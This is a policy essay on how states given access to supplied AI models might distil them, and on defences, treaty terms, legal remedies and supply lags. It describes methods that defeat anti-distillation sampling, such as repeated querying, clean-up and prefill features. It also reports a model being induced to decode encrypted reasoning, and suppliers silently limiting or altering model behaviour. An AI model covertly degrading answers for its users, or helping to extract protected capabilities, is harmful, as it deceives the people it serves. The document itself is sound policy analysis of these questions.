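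The trade-off is unattractive. Libon and colleagues report that the method makes a student lose about 40% of its accuracy when the teacher loses about 20%, in tests on school arithmetic with small models. In the settings they describe as high-utility, the teacher could get up to three problems in ten wrong. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) includes an example in which the sampling leaves mixed languages and malformed fragments in the reasoning even though the final answer is right. The paper proposes an alternative meant to keep the text fluent. Anyone testing such a defence should therefore read the text as well as marking the answers.

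The student's loss may not last either. Javaheri and colleagues distilled a model with half a billion parameters from teachers whose accuracy the sampling had reduced by 10%, 30% and 86%. At 10% and 30%, the student almost caught up with one trained on clean traces after both had gone through reinforcement learning. It also did better than with reinforcement learning alone, so the protected traces still helped it. Only the 86% setting did lasting harm, and no customer would pay for a teacher that inaccurate.

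Libon and colleagues explain why published verdicts on this method differ. Most tests assume a collector who asks each question once and trains on whatever comes back. Libon and colleagues propose describing the collector by its query budget (how many requests it can make), its data budget (how many different problems it has) and the features the API offers. With a large query budget, a collector can ask the same question repeatedly and keep the better answers. Even with both budgets unchanged from the original test, ordinary clean-up of the collected text raised the student's accuracy well above the published figure. Their case study examines an API feature that lets a customer write the start of the model's reply. They chose it because some suppliers offer it and Anthropic has withdrawn it from its newer models.

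A recipient state's offices and universities would produce more varied problems than any of these studies used, and its agreement would entitle it to a great many requests. Results against a collector who asks once are therefore weak evidence of how well a defence would work against a state.

### What a recipient state could accept

Hiding reasoning would do little harm to most recipients, because their hospitals and tax offices would still get the correct answers and usable explanations they need. Tying reasoning to an account would cause some trouble if each ministry had its own, but Anthropic automatically links accounts that belong to the same parent organisation, so a government could put its ministries' accounts under one parent. A recipient might reasonably ask for some way to inspect full reasoning traces when it investigates a harmful decision.

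Blocked requests would be more noticeable. If the 0.1% ceiling applies to every request, a country sending 18 billion requests a year could have up to 18 million legitimate ones blocked, or about 49,000 a day. It might have to pay for some of them under Anthropic's present policy. A supplier could waive the charge and give the state a fast way to report mistakes. An openly blocked request is a nuisance, but the user knows to try again or ask a person.

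An older supplied model may lack protections against distillation. Anthropic plans to put its two-stage classifiers on future models strong enough to attract distillers, but not necessarily on weaker ones, so a model supplied a year behind the frontier might never have had them. The supplier would then have to add them, as OpenAI says it is partly doing for GPT-6 Astra. Models that run on other companies' machines may also be less well protected, since OpenAI has said it still needs to bring partner-hosted versions up to the standard of its own products. Models hosted in the recipient's territory would be even harder to protect.

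If the supplier needs to withhold only a narrow capability, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, it could have the model refuse to demonstrate it. Javaheri and colleagues note reports that Fable 5's refusal of cybersecurity requests stopped one attempt to distil that skill. But refusals may not be enough. OpenAI warns that a student model trained on harmless coding and defensive work may pick up skills that are also useful for attacks. Anthropic says that Z.AI extracted hacking skills from American models for GLM-5.3, which US government testers rated the most capable open-weight model in that field.

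The supplier has promised a dependable model in return for the state's restraint. Secretly returning wrong answers would break that promise and could injure people. Even a 5% error rate added on purpose would be unacceptable in a clinic. Altering answers only for suspected distillers would not help much, because the supplier's suspicions would often be wrong. In the earlier example of 20 recipient states, nearly four out of five of the states that traffic monitoring flagged were honest.

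The practice would probably not stay secret, either. According to Libon and colleagues, leaked source code for Claude Code showed that Anthropic's API had been silently adding fabricated tool definitions to some sessions. Governments would test a supplied model thoroughly. Because every model makes mistakes, one proven case of tampering would leave them permanently suspicious, unable to tell ordinary mistakes from sabotage.

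Secretly weakening a model without making its answers wrong would cause some of the same distrust. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* criticises Anthropic for silently limiting Fable's help with frontier AI development. It contrasts this with Anthropic's handling of suspected distillation, where Anthropic switches the user to an Opus model and tells them. A state could plan around an announced switch, and could complain if it thought the supplier had made a mistake.

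A recipient that feared secret tampering, like one that feared losing access, would have a reason to distil the supplied model as insurance. The defence would then encourage the distillation it was meant to prevent, and would also give a state that had kept its promise a fair reason to leave the bargain.

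## Whether contracts, law and inspection can bind a recipient state

A supplier that can't reliably detect distillation, or make its outputs useless for training, has to rely on the recipient's promise not to distil. American developers already ask their customers for such a promise, and the US government has threatened Chinese companies that ignored it. But the strongest legal arguments against those companies concern fake accounts and evaded access controls, and would be harder to use against a recipient state with a real account.

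### What customers promise now

OpenAI forbids business customers to use its models' answers to develop AI models that compete with its products, unless an exception applies. OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023) included an exception for models that mainly classify or organise data. OpenAI is stricter with individual users in that it also forbids them to extract answers automatically. Anthropic restricts the training of competing systems without its permission, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

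Competition with the supplier is the wrong test for an access bargain. An army laboratory could distil the supplied model into one that finds software flaws and never sell it, so it arguably would not be competing with anyone. A publisher that trained a small reading tutor and sold it abroad might compete with the supplier without coming close to the capability the recipient state agreed to forgo.

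The promise also binds only the customer who made it. A developer who buys saved conversations from a proxy service has promised OpenAI nothing, so a breach of contract claim against that developer would probably fail. In ConductAtlas' August 2026 copy of the *OpenAI Business Terms*, OpenAI assigns to the customer all its rights in the output, "if any", so it keeps no property in the text that it could assert against someone else.

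### Whether anyone owns the answers

It is hard to say what a distiller has stolen under American law, although US officials often call distillation theft. Sokhansanj (2026) reviews the possibilities in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI. Copyright protects AI-generated text only where a human contributed enough of the authorship, and a distiller never sees the developer's code. Patent law offers no better basis for a claim, because a distiller doesn't copy a patented implementation.

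Trade secret law protects information only if its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep it secret, and anyone with an account can read a model's ordinary answers. The nearest precedent is *Compulife v. Newman*, in which a federal appeals court allowed a claim against a competitor accused of copying online insurance quotes in bulk. Sokhansanj considers this the outer limit of such protection, since the case involved a proprietary database and allegations of copied code.

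He adds that the argument would be stronger if distillers had obtained full hidden reasoning, but in July 2026 he saw no evidence that they had. In September, Anthropic said that Moonshot and DeepSeek had got Claude to turn encrypted references to its reasoning back into text. If that is true, the developers now have a much stronger trade secret claim over reasoning traces, because encryption is an obvious effort to keep them secret. Their claim over ordinary answers is still weak.

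That leaves the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. Since the Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *Van Buren v. United States*, breaking a website's terms has generally not been enough to violate the act, but using false identities to get back in after a ban might violate it. Sokhansanj thinks this is the most promising route against the Chinese campaigns, and he may be right, but it would not help against a state that logged in under its own name and saved the answers.

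### Washington's response

The White House set out its position on 23 April 2026 in a memorandum signed by Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. The memorandum, quoted in Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026), committed the administration to share information with developers, help them coordinate, work with them on best practices, and "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a policy memo, called for more specific accountability mechanisms.

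A day earlier, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had backed the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act by 43 votes to 0, according to The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). The bill would require the government to identify distillers within 180 days and publish a list of them. It would let the president freeze their assets and require officials to consider them for the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive controlled American goods. The sanctions are optional, which Just Security considers a strength because the president can offer to withhold them if a company changes its conduct.

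In July, Commerce Department officials met Chinese regulators in Chengdu and warned that some of the collection could amount to theft of intellectual property. A US official told Reuters that the Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against such theft, but made no concrete commitments. If Sokhansanj's analysis is right, the offer would cover little of the conduct, because little of it would qualify as theft of intellectual property.

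The argument became public on 22 July, when the White House official accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*). The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" for covert campaigns amounting to theft. On 27 July, China's Ministry of Commerce responded by accusing the US of "AI hegemony" and warning that it would take all necessary measures (China Daily, 2026, *US warned over AI sanctions threat*).

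By mid-October the government had listed nobody over distillation (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). A month later, Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging Congress to pass the Model Theft Act and the administration to use the Entity List. In early December, congressional leaders cleared three measures for the annual defence bill, all about chips and chipmaking equipment (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*). If the Model Theft Act doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), but the unanimous committee vote suggests a new version could find support. No American developer appears to have sued any of the accused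 companies over distillation.

A company can keep advancing after the United States puts it on the Entity List. The Commerce Department listed Zhipu, the company behind Z.AI, in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military. Twenty months later, NIST rated Zhipu's newest model the most capable open-weight model in hacking, according to a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China (2026). The listing restricted Zhipu's supply of American technology and was not meant to stop it collecting answers from AI models, so this isn't a fair test of a penalty for distillation. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) describes some of the gaps in these listings, including rented computing in Southeast Asia and new subsidiaries that listed companies create within weeks.

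### Suing a government

A company that caught a recipient state distilling would have a clear breach, but it would need a court with jurisdiction over that state. Governments are generally immune from suit in other countries' courts. American law makes exceptions for commercial activity and for states that waive immunity or agree to arbitrate, so a careful contract can prevent a state from claiming immunity from suit. Collecting damages is harder, because creditors can usually seize only property that the state uses for business. In 2014, an arbitral tribunal in The Hague ordered Russia to pay about $50 billion to former shareholders of the oil company Yukos. The shareholders were still pursuing Russian assets more than a decade later.

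Damages would also be a poor remedy. The company might lose few sales, since the recipient could keep paying for access while it distilled. The larger harm is that a state now has a capability it had agreed to forgo. That harm falls on the supplier's government, the recipient's neighbours and other recipients that kept their promises, none of which is a party to the company's contract. The central promise therefore belongs in a treaty between governments, with the company's terms of service attached.

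### The case for supply under enforceable terms

Supporters of a bargain can fairly reply that the Chinese cases are a bad guide to what a treaty could achieve, because a recipient state would have lawful access to lose. Its schools, hospitals and companies would depend on the supplied model, and it would want the next version. It would also have signed in its own name and agreed to inspections, so if it broke its promise, the supplier wouldn't have to trace proxy accounts to identify it.

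Enforceable terms could also remove some of the reasons for cheating. A state that wants a small medical model in its own language could apply to train one on the supplied model's answers instead of doing it secretly. If the supplier promised not to cut off access without notice and a hearing, the state would have less reason to distill a model as insurance against losing access.

Just Security's proposal for the Chinese companies sets conditions for lifting each penalty, so that a company that stops distilling and dismantles its fake accounts can expect relief. A treaty should do the same, because a state that cannot get its penalties lifted after a first violation has little reason not to commit a second.

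### What the agreement would have to contain

The hardest clause to draft defines what the recipient may not do. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) covers unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to build or improve another model, where the user evades access controls, uses false credentials, or breaks terms that specifically prohibit such training. Maldonado (2026), in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, objects that terms of service are private contracts that change often and prohibit much harmless conduct. She would define the offence as intentional account fraud combined with systematic extraction. That is sensible for companies facing US sanctions, but a state that extracts capabilities through its official allocation commits no fraud, so her definition would not cover it.

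The bill would also let officials infer a user's purpose from the volume and timing of requests, their concentration on particular skills, and coordination between accounts. Khilar's experiments showed that honest testing of a model can produce the same patterns, so a treaty should treat them as grounds for an inspection but not as proof.

The term "derivative model" in the Senate's draft defence bill is a better starting point. According to Zhou, it covers models whose weights, parameters or training outputs derive substantially from a restricted system, including by distillation. The Senate wrote it to keep Chinese models out of the Pentagon, but it would also work here because it applies based on where a model came from, regardless of whether the user lied to get access. "Substantially" would need to be defined, and a count of training examples would be a poor measure because a student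 model can improve markedly from fewer than a thousand well-chosen ones.

The agreement could instead define a prohibited derivative by both its origin and its capability. A domestic model would meet the definition if its developers had used the supplied model to write, select or grade its training data, and it scored above an agreed level on tests of the forgone capability. Everything below that level would be allowed, including letters and software that people write with the supplied model, and classifiers of the kind OpenAI exempted. Developers of larger models would register them and could then train them openly on the supplied model's answers. The definition should cover the supplied model's outputs no matter who collected them, so that buying logs from another country is also a breach.

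A rule against distillation is useful as an early warning even if the recipient has already promised not to develop the forgone capability by any means. Inspectors who find a watermark in an unregistered model can act while the model is still below the forbidden level, and they don't have to prove what the government intended to do with it.

Volume limits would be the simplest clause to enforce and probably the least useful. In the earlier example, a million reasoning traces were a tiny share of a country's 18 billion requests a year, so a national limit high enough for schools and offices would not prevent their collection. Limits would have to apply to bulk automated access. Even then, if 1,000 registered projects could each request 1,000 long answers a year, the state could still collect a million traces. Such limits might slow a recipient by a year or so.

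The recipient and the inspectors need to compromise over who keeps the logs. The recipient could store the records on its own machines and give inspectors only a hash of each one, a short code that changes if anyone alters the record. At 32 bytes each, the hashes for 18 billion requests would fit on one ordinary disk, taking up less than 600 gigabytes. In a dispute, the recipient would open selected records and the inspectors would check them against the hashes. This keeps police and health files private unless there is a reason to look at them. If the recipient hosts the model, the sealed machine has to produce the hashes itself, because otherwise the state could leave records out.

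The recipient would also declare the starting model, data sources and chips used in each training run. Inspectors could check a declaration by rerunning part of the training. Yonadav Shavit, a computer scientist, suggested in 2023 that developers save copies of a model during training, so that an inspector can later rerun one stretch and see whether the declared data leads from one copy to the next. Rerunning 1% of the example run described earlier would take 13 chip-hours. A program inside the recipient's data centre could also compare the declared data with the logs and report only how much matched.

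These checks work only on models that the state has declared. To check undeclared models, inspectors would need the right to visit data centres at short notice and query any large model they found there, including those in ministries. Governments are reluctant to use such powers even when they have them. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a surprise inspection of another, and no member appears to have done so since the treaty took effect in 1997.

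Penalties should rise with the seriousness of the breach and leave public services running for as long as possible.

| What inspectors find | Response | What the recipient does to reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing logs or a late declaration | Extra inspections | Completes the record |
| Bulk collection outside a registered project | Loss of bulk API access | Deletes the answers and reopens the project under supervision |
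| Unregistered derivative model below the forbidden level | No newer supplied models; a pause in chip deliveries | Registers the model and submits it to testing |
| Derivative model above the forbidden level | Staged withdrawal of access; joint sanctions by the suppliers and other recipients | Stops using the model and accepts regular testing of any successor |

### Runs too small to notice

Many proposals for limiting AI by treaty rely on measuring computing power, because inspectors can count the thousands of chips that large training runs need. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, published a draft agreement that would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ operations and post-training above $10^{23}$. The imitation run calculated earlier, for a 32-billion-parameter student, takes about $1.9 \times 10^{21}$ operations, roughly a fiftieth of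 the post-training limit.

The later training stages come closer to the limit. The Qwen team's on-policy distillation would take around $10^{22}$ operations and its reinforcement learning about $10^{23}$ when scaled up to a 32-billion-parameter student, if the chips ran at the same efficiency throughout. They would probably run less efficiently in practice, which would lower the count. A limit like the Institute's would therefore not restrict imitation at all, but it might restrict a state that wanted to go on to reinforcement learning with a larger student.

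A lower limit would be hard to enforce. A state with 10,000 advanced chips has 240,000 chip-hours available every day, and the imitation run needs about 1,300, or half of one per cent. To catch it, inspectors would have to account for almost everything the country's data centres did, including thousands of harmless jobs of the same size.

The main proposals for access bargains contain no clause on distillation, but American state legislators have tried to write one. The version of New York's RAISE Act that passed in June 2025 defined a frontier model as one that took more than $10^{26}$ operations and over $100 million of computing to train, or one made by distilling a frontier model at a cost of more than $5 million. The idea is good, but the $5 million threshold is too high for an access bargain, since the traces and training in the example would cost little more than $200,000. A treaty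 could drop the cost threshold and apply the rule to any student that passes the capability tests. Enforcement would then depend on inspectors finding the student itself, because it would be too small to give them any other sign that it exists.

### What cutting off supply achieves

The supplier's most obvious penalty is to end access, but that doesn't remove a student model the recipient has already distilled. The House Homeland Security Committee compares Chinese AI models in American products with Huawei's telecommunications equipment, which Congress spent $5 billion to remove. The chairmen consider the models worse, because anyone can download one once, adapt it and pass it on under another name. A distilled student can be copied in the same way, so even if the recipient promises to delete it, inspectors can't confirm that no copy remains.

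The penalty also shrinks as the student improves. Suppose the supplied model is worth $V$ a year to the recipient and its own student is worth $v$. While the state has both, it uses the supplied model, and the student adds a smaller value $i$ as insurance against losing access. If the supplier detects distillation with probability $d$ and then cuts off access, the state is left with $v$. A state that considers nothing else gains by distilling when

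$$(1-d)(V+i) + d\,v > V, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad (1-d)\,i > d\,(V-v)$$

A state caught distilling loses only $V-v$, the difference in value between the supplied model and the student. Suppose $V$ is 100 and $d$ is 45%, the lower detection rate in the watermark experiments. If the student is worth 50, the state gains by distilling only if it values the insurance at more than 41. If the student is worth 90, the threshold falls to about 8. Distillation therefore weakens the main penalty for being caught. Every abrupt cut-off, like the one that followed the US order of June 2026, also raises $i$, the value of the insurance, for every recipient.

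The supplier would also hesitate to cut off access, because it provides that access in exchange for restraint. A state that has lost access has no further reason not to develop the forgone capability openly, starting from its student. The supplier needs another penalty, worth $P$ to the recipient, which changes the right-hand side to $d\,(V-v+P)$. Withholding chip deliveries is a good candidate because the student cannot replace chips. Trade measures would also work, but only if the other suppliers joined in.

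### Plutonium from a supplied reactor

Governments have faced a similar problem with nuclear power. Uranium fuel produces plutonium as it burns in a reactor, and chemical reprocessing can separate the plutonium for use in new fuel or in a bomb. A supplier of fuel for electricity therefore also provides the raw material for a weapon it doesn't want the buyer to have. The United States deals with this through cooperation agreements under section 123 of its Atomic Energy Act. Since Congress tightened the law in 1978, a new agreement with a state that has no nuclear weapons must give Washington a veto over reprocessing. The veto covers both the supplied fuel and material produced from it, much as a clause on derivative models would cover a student model as well as the answers used to train it.

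Congress acted largely because of India. In 1956, Canada agreed to supply a research reactor, later known as CIRUS, and the United States supplied heavy water, which the reactor needed to run. India promised to use them for peaceful purposes, but neither supplier obtained inspections or a veto over reprocessing. India built its own reprocessing plant, and on 18 May 1974 it exploded a device made with plutonium from CIRUS. It called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion and denied breaking its promise. Canada had warned in 1971 that it would not accept this interpretation of the promise.

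Canada suspended nuclear cooperation within days and ended it in 1976, but by then India had the plutonium and knew how to make more. The State Department at first said that the American heavy water had not been involved because India had replaced it over the years, but later conceded that some of it probably had been. An AI supplier would face a similar dispute over which model's answers had been used to train a student model.

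The outcome was different at India's Tarapur power station, which the United States supplied under a 1963 agreement that required inspections. India could reprocess the spent fuel only if both governments agreed that inspectors could safeguard the process, and the United States never agreed. It stopped supplying fuel after the 1978 law, and France took over as supplier. India argued that it was entitled to reprocess, but it kept the spent fuel in storage and went on admitting inspectors even after the agreement expired in 1993.

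The same government treated the two supplies very differently, and the stricter terms probably explain part of the difference. But India also had other reactors to provide plutonium for weapons, so it gave up little by leaving Tarapur's alone. A recipient state with a good open-weight model might likewise obey a rule against distilling the supplied model because it had no need to break the rule. India's punishment didn't last. In 2008, the suppliers' group formed in response to its test allowed it to buy nuclear fuel and technology again, and the United States agreed to let it reprocess American-origin fuel under inspection.

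The comparison is weakest where inspectors do their counting. They measure the plutonium at a site and compare it with the records:

$$\text{missing material} = (\text{opening stock} + \text{arrivals} - \text{removals}) - \text{closing stock}$$

In nuclear material accounting, a discrepancy well above the measurement error means that someone may have taken material. This method doesn't work for a model's answers, because a state can copy them all and leave the originals in place. A reprocessing plant is also a large building with thick shielding, and it releases gases that outsiders can sometimes detect, whereas a distillation run looks like any other job in a data centre. Suppliers can ask for nuclear material back, a right that the US Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 requires in new agreements, but returning a model file doesn't show that the recipient has kept no copies.

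The closest nuclear equivalent of an access bargain is the 2009 agreement in which the United Arab Emirates promised the United States not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel. The Emirates can ask to renegotiate if Washington gives another state in the region better terms, and AI recipients would probably want a similar clause. The promise appears to have held, but the Emirates had a strong practical reason to keep it, because their reactors would eventually shut down if foreign companies stopped delivering fuel. A state that lost access to a supplied AI model could keep running the student model it had distilled for as long as it had chips.

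## Whether a longer lag would make up for distillation

Inspectors may never find a student model that a ministry keeps to itself, and cutting off access to the supplied model doesn't remove the student. A supplier could instead assume some distillation will happen and supply older models from the start. This requires no evidence about the recipient or cooperation from it, because the supplier alone decides when to release each model.

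### How a teacher's age carries over to its student

Suppose the best model in existence gains $r$ points a year on an index such as ECI, and the supplied model is $L$ months behind it. The recipient takes $c$ months to collect answers and train, and its student ends up $s$ points short of the teacher. When the student is ready, the model it learned from is $L + c$ months behind the frontier. The frontier takes $12s/r$ months to gain $s$ points, so the shortfall adds that many months:

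$$\text{domestic lag} = L + c + \frac{12\,s}{r}$$

If the frontier gains 15 points a year, a shortfall of 4 points equals 3.2 months. With a supply lag of 6 months and 3 months to collect and train, the domestic lag is then 12.2 months. Each month added to the supply lag adds a month to the domestic lag, so a supplier that wanted to keep the recipient 18 months behind would need a supply lag of 11.8 months.

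These inputs are only illustrative. Epoch AI allows about three months for a new training run, but that figure is for large models. The imitation run priced earlier, for a 32-billion-parameter student, would take a day on 64 chips. A recipient might therefore finish in a month, spending most of it choosing prompts and checking answers. The domestic lag would then fall to 10.2 months.

OpenAI's small models, which Epoch AI describes as distilled from larger ones, give a rough idea of how far a student falls short of its teacher. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-5 mini scored 4.1 points below GPT-5, and GPT-5.4 mini scored 7.2 points below GPT-5.4. A shortfall of 7.2 points would put the student 14.7 months behind. A recipient's student might do worse than OpenAI's because the recipient would lack the teacher's full reasoning, which OpenAI could use. It might also do better, because OpenAI chose small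 students to save money and a recipient could choose a larger one.

If the frontier gained 30 points a year, the lag would fall from 12.2 months to 10.6, but the student would be about 26 points behind instead of 15. The lag in months matters to a supplier that wants time to fix software before others can attack it, while the gap in points matters to one that wants to stay much stronger than the recipient.

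Epoch AI's scores allow a rough check of the formula. Suppose a recipient had started collecting on 1 June 2026 from the best model of six months earlier, Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.1. A student 4 points weaker would have scored 149.1 when it was ready on 1 September. GPT-5 was the first model to pass that score, on 7 August 2025, so the student would have been almost 13 months behind the frontier.

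The formula gives the lag on the day the student is finished. The lag then grows by a month every month until the recipient trains another student. If the recipient distilled a new student every six months, its lag would range from 12.2 to 18.2 months, as long as the supplier kept upgrading the supplied model. If the supplier upgraded it only once a year, the recipient would do best to distil it straight after each upgrade.

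The case for supplying AI models later is that an older teacher holds the student back however the recipient uses it, whether by writing special prompts, saving the answers it gives civil servants in ordinary use, or having it grade the student's attempts. The supplier also doesn't have to accuse anyone of distillation. A wider gap might even discourage a race, as in the models of competition that Dennis and colleagues cite.

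However, a longer lag only postpones the day the recipient reaches a fixed level of forgone capability. If the frontier reached that level in January 2027, the student in the example would reach it about a year later, in January 2028. A supply lag of 11.8 months would move the date to July 2028, which helps if somebody uses the extra half-year to prepare.

### Where the formula breaks down

The most important assumption is that the student learns only from the supplied model. Chinese developers have not restricted themselves this way. According to *US-Embargo wirft China bei KI-Entwicklung offenbar zurück*, a Reuters report carried by cash.ch, one insider said that Moonshot had turned to Google's and Meta's models because Claude and ChatGPT had become harder to reach. Moonshot rejects the accusations of distillation. If a recipient can do the same, $L$ is the lag of the newest model it can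 query, and a supplier that waits longer than its competitors gains nothing. Purchased logs of conversations with current models would reduce $L$ to almost zero and the domestic lag to about 6 months.

The formula also no longer holds if the student keeps improving through its own training. Suppose reinforcement learning takes two more months and lifts the student from 4 points below its teacher to 4 points above. With a supply lag of 6 months, the domestic lag is then 6 + 3 + 2 − 3.2, or 7.8 months. Even with a supply lag of 11.8 months, it is only 13.6 months. A recipient that kept improving its model at the frontier's pace would never fall further behind and would need a teacher only once. Moonshot comes close to that pace, improving by 13.8 points a year on scaling01's estimate. This exception mostly applies to states with experienced laboratories.

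For some skills, distilling from an older model may not put the student at any disadvantage, since old models such as QwQ-32B can still be the best teachers.

The biggest problem for a supplier is that anyone can download open-weight models. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best of these trailed the frontier by about four months. A state that downloads a model has not trained it, but if it adapts the model on its own chips, it still has the capability. The table compares that four-month floor with the example, keeping the other inputs the same.

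| Supply lag (months) | Student's lag (months) | Supplied model compared with the best open-weight model | Student compared with the best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.2 | 4 months ahead | 2.2 months behind |
| 3 | 9.2 | 1 month ahead | 5.2 months behind |
| 6 | 12.2 | 2 months behind | 8.2 months behind |
| 11.8 | 18.0 | 7.8 months behind | 14 months behind |

In the example, even a student distilled from the newest closed model would be worse overall than a model the state could have downloaded. The student from the check above would have scored 149.1 in September 2026, while Kimi K3, which anyone could already download, scored 157.3. K3 was also better than the teacher, so a longer supply lag would not have changed the recipient's general ability.

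The floor is lower for some skills and by some measures. In hacking, the best open-weight model trailed by six to seven months in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public benchmarks with private ones and finds that public scores understate the gap "almost by a factor of two", which would make the overall gap nearly eight months. Its evidence is limited and its data are, by its own account, imperfect. But even with an eight-month floor, the student in the example would be four months behind the best open model. With that floor, a supply lag of six months would at least give the recipient a better model than it could download.

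Some states lack the hardware to run the best open model. At the precision assumed earlier for R1, a state would need about 70 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to load K3. A state without that many chips would have to rent them or use a smaller, weaker model.

Open-weight developers could also stop publishing. Epoch AI notes that companies keep changing their minds about whether to release their models openly, and that Alibaba has recently leaned towards closed releases. If nobody published a better open model for about eight months, the best one available would go from four months behind to twelve, the same as the distilled student, and the age of the supplied model would matter again.

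### What a longer lag costs

At 15 points a year, lengthening the supply lag from 6 to 11.8 months would lower the capability of every recipient's models by about 7 points. Epoch AI compares a gap of 8 points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In the earlier example of 20 recipient states, the 16 honest states would have to accept much weaker models because the other four were distilling.

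A longer lag would also weaken recipient states' security. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that Z.AI's open-weight GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 for each of six releases. A recipient defending its hospitals with a model 11.8 months old would face attackers whose free model was about five months more advanced. *Cut Off*, Anton Leicht's essay on access to frontier AI, argues more generally that firms and defenders need the best AI available because their rivals and attackers will be using it.

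A longer lag would also give the recipient less reason to keep its promise not to distill. A state caught distilling loses the difference between the value of the supplied model and the value of its fallback. Suppose that the supplied model, with its technical support, is worth 100 to the state and an open-weight fallback is worth 80. If the chance of detection is 45%, the state gains by breaking its promise only if it values having its own model as insurance at more than about 16. If a longer lag reduces the value of the supplied model to 90 and the fallback is still worth 80, that threshold falls to about 8.

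Many states will have such a fallback. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) advises dependent states to treat access to frontier models as revocable and to regularly test switching security-critical work to open-weight models hosted at home. It cites a June 2026 directive, NSPM-11, under which American national security agencies are to do something similar by adapting models from diverse suppliers. A recipient that follows this advice will already know how well it could manage without the supplied model.

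A longer lag would also help rival suppliers. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) quotes a software executive who saw open-weight use surge because flagship models were "too expensive". Mozilla's chief technology officer told Axios that cheaper models can handle many routine tasks for as little as a fiftieth of the cost. Schools and tax offices have a lot of routine work, so an old supplied model would have to compete with these cheaper models on price. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) warns that severe limits on access will probably push users to informal channels and providers outside Western regulation. Chinese open-weight developers also do not ask users to give up building their own models.

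The recipient might also doubt the supplier's motives. Leicht expects capabilities on the level of Anthropic's Mythos to become very cheap within a year, while each new frontier model will cost more to run than the last. Supplying an older model would therefore free computing power that the supplier could sell to other customers. A state told that it was getting a year-old model to prevent distillation could reasonably suspect that the supplier was saving money.

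Ending a long lag is also risky. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* considers whether developers should keep their public models well behind their internal ones to give defenders a bigger advantage. It warns that the strategy would take discipline and cost a lot of money, and that the delay could prove harmful if public capabilities later jumped. A supplier that returned from a lag of 11.8 months to one of 6 would cause such a jump, giving the recipient about 7 points of capability in a single upgrade.

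### Restrictions that name distillation

No developer or government appears to have given distillation as its reason for delaying a whole model. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release because of its ability to find and exploit security flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* describes a new classifier built with the US government after somebody reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards against hacking requests. *Are frontier models really too dangerous?*, a blog post, quotes The Verge's report that OpenAI would at first give GPT-5.6 only to a small group of enterprise customers, at the Trump administration's request. A government could easily have raised distillation in private in any of these cases.

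Proposals for access bargains do not appear to set a supply lag with distillation in mind either, though the literature is small and scattered, so one that does may exist. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes two ways for participating states to use a shared frontier model. Their users could query it directly, or a licensed organisation in each state could receive the model and provide access to it. The description specifies no lag for either arrangement, but it notes that the first, central access, lowers the risk of theft.

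Leicht comes closest to the idea, but he presents it as a forecast. He estimates that the developers who follow the leaders are 6 to 9 months behind, attributes part of their success to distillation, and doubts that a company can recover its research costs if others copy each model within six months. He therefore expects stricter identity checks, more restrictive access by default, and conditions that depend on geopolitics, with most customers getting a new model some months after its first users. He thinks this would be bad for the world and wants governments to avoid it.

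The one restriction that explicitly covers distillation applies to individual requests. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), when Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, classifiers flagged requests related to hacking, biology, chemistry and distillation, and the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered them instead. In effect, anyone whose request looks like distillation gets a model with a longer lag. The two models came out 12 days apart, but Opus 4.8 scored 4.8 points lower on Epoch AI's index, which is about four months of progress at 14 points a year.

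The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 curbs target China* (2026) says that Fable 5 "quietly" passed such requests to Opus 4.8, but this confuses the announced switch with Anthropic's silent limits on frontier model work. Anthropic expected the silent limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to documentation that the programmer Simon Willison quotes. After complaints, Anthropic made the limits visible within two days but kept them in place.

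There is little evidence that rerouting works. Kyle Chan of Brookings told the South China Morning Post that Chinese developers "might find it nearly impossible now" to use Anthropic's latest model to speed up their own work. But if the US agencies are right that Moonshot trained K3 on Fable 5's data, such use was at least possible in that case.

### Narrower measures

Instead of giving every recipient an older model, a supplier can try to hold back students by increasing the other terms in the formula. To match an extra 5.8 months of supply lag, it would have to make collection and training take 5.8 months longer or increase the student's shortfall from 4 points to about 11. Hiding the reasoning might achieve that, but probably only against a recipient that can't run reinforcement learning.

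Finished products that hide the model's reasoning would do more to limit distillation, but local companies can't build on them. A supplier could therefore put its newest model into tutoring and medical services while offering an older one through the API. Schools and hospitals would get the current model, and the delay would mostly affect software developers. Leicht expects something similar to happen commercially, where most customers get only limited products and only approved firms get unrestricted API access.

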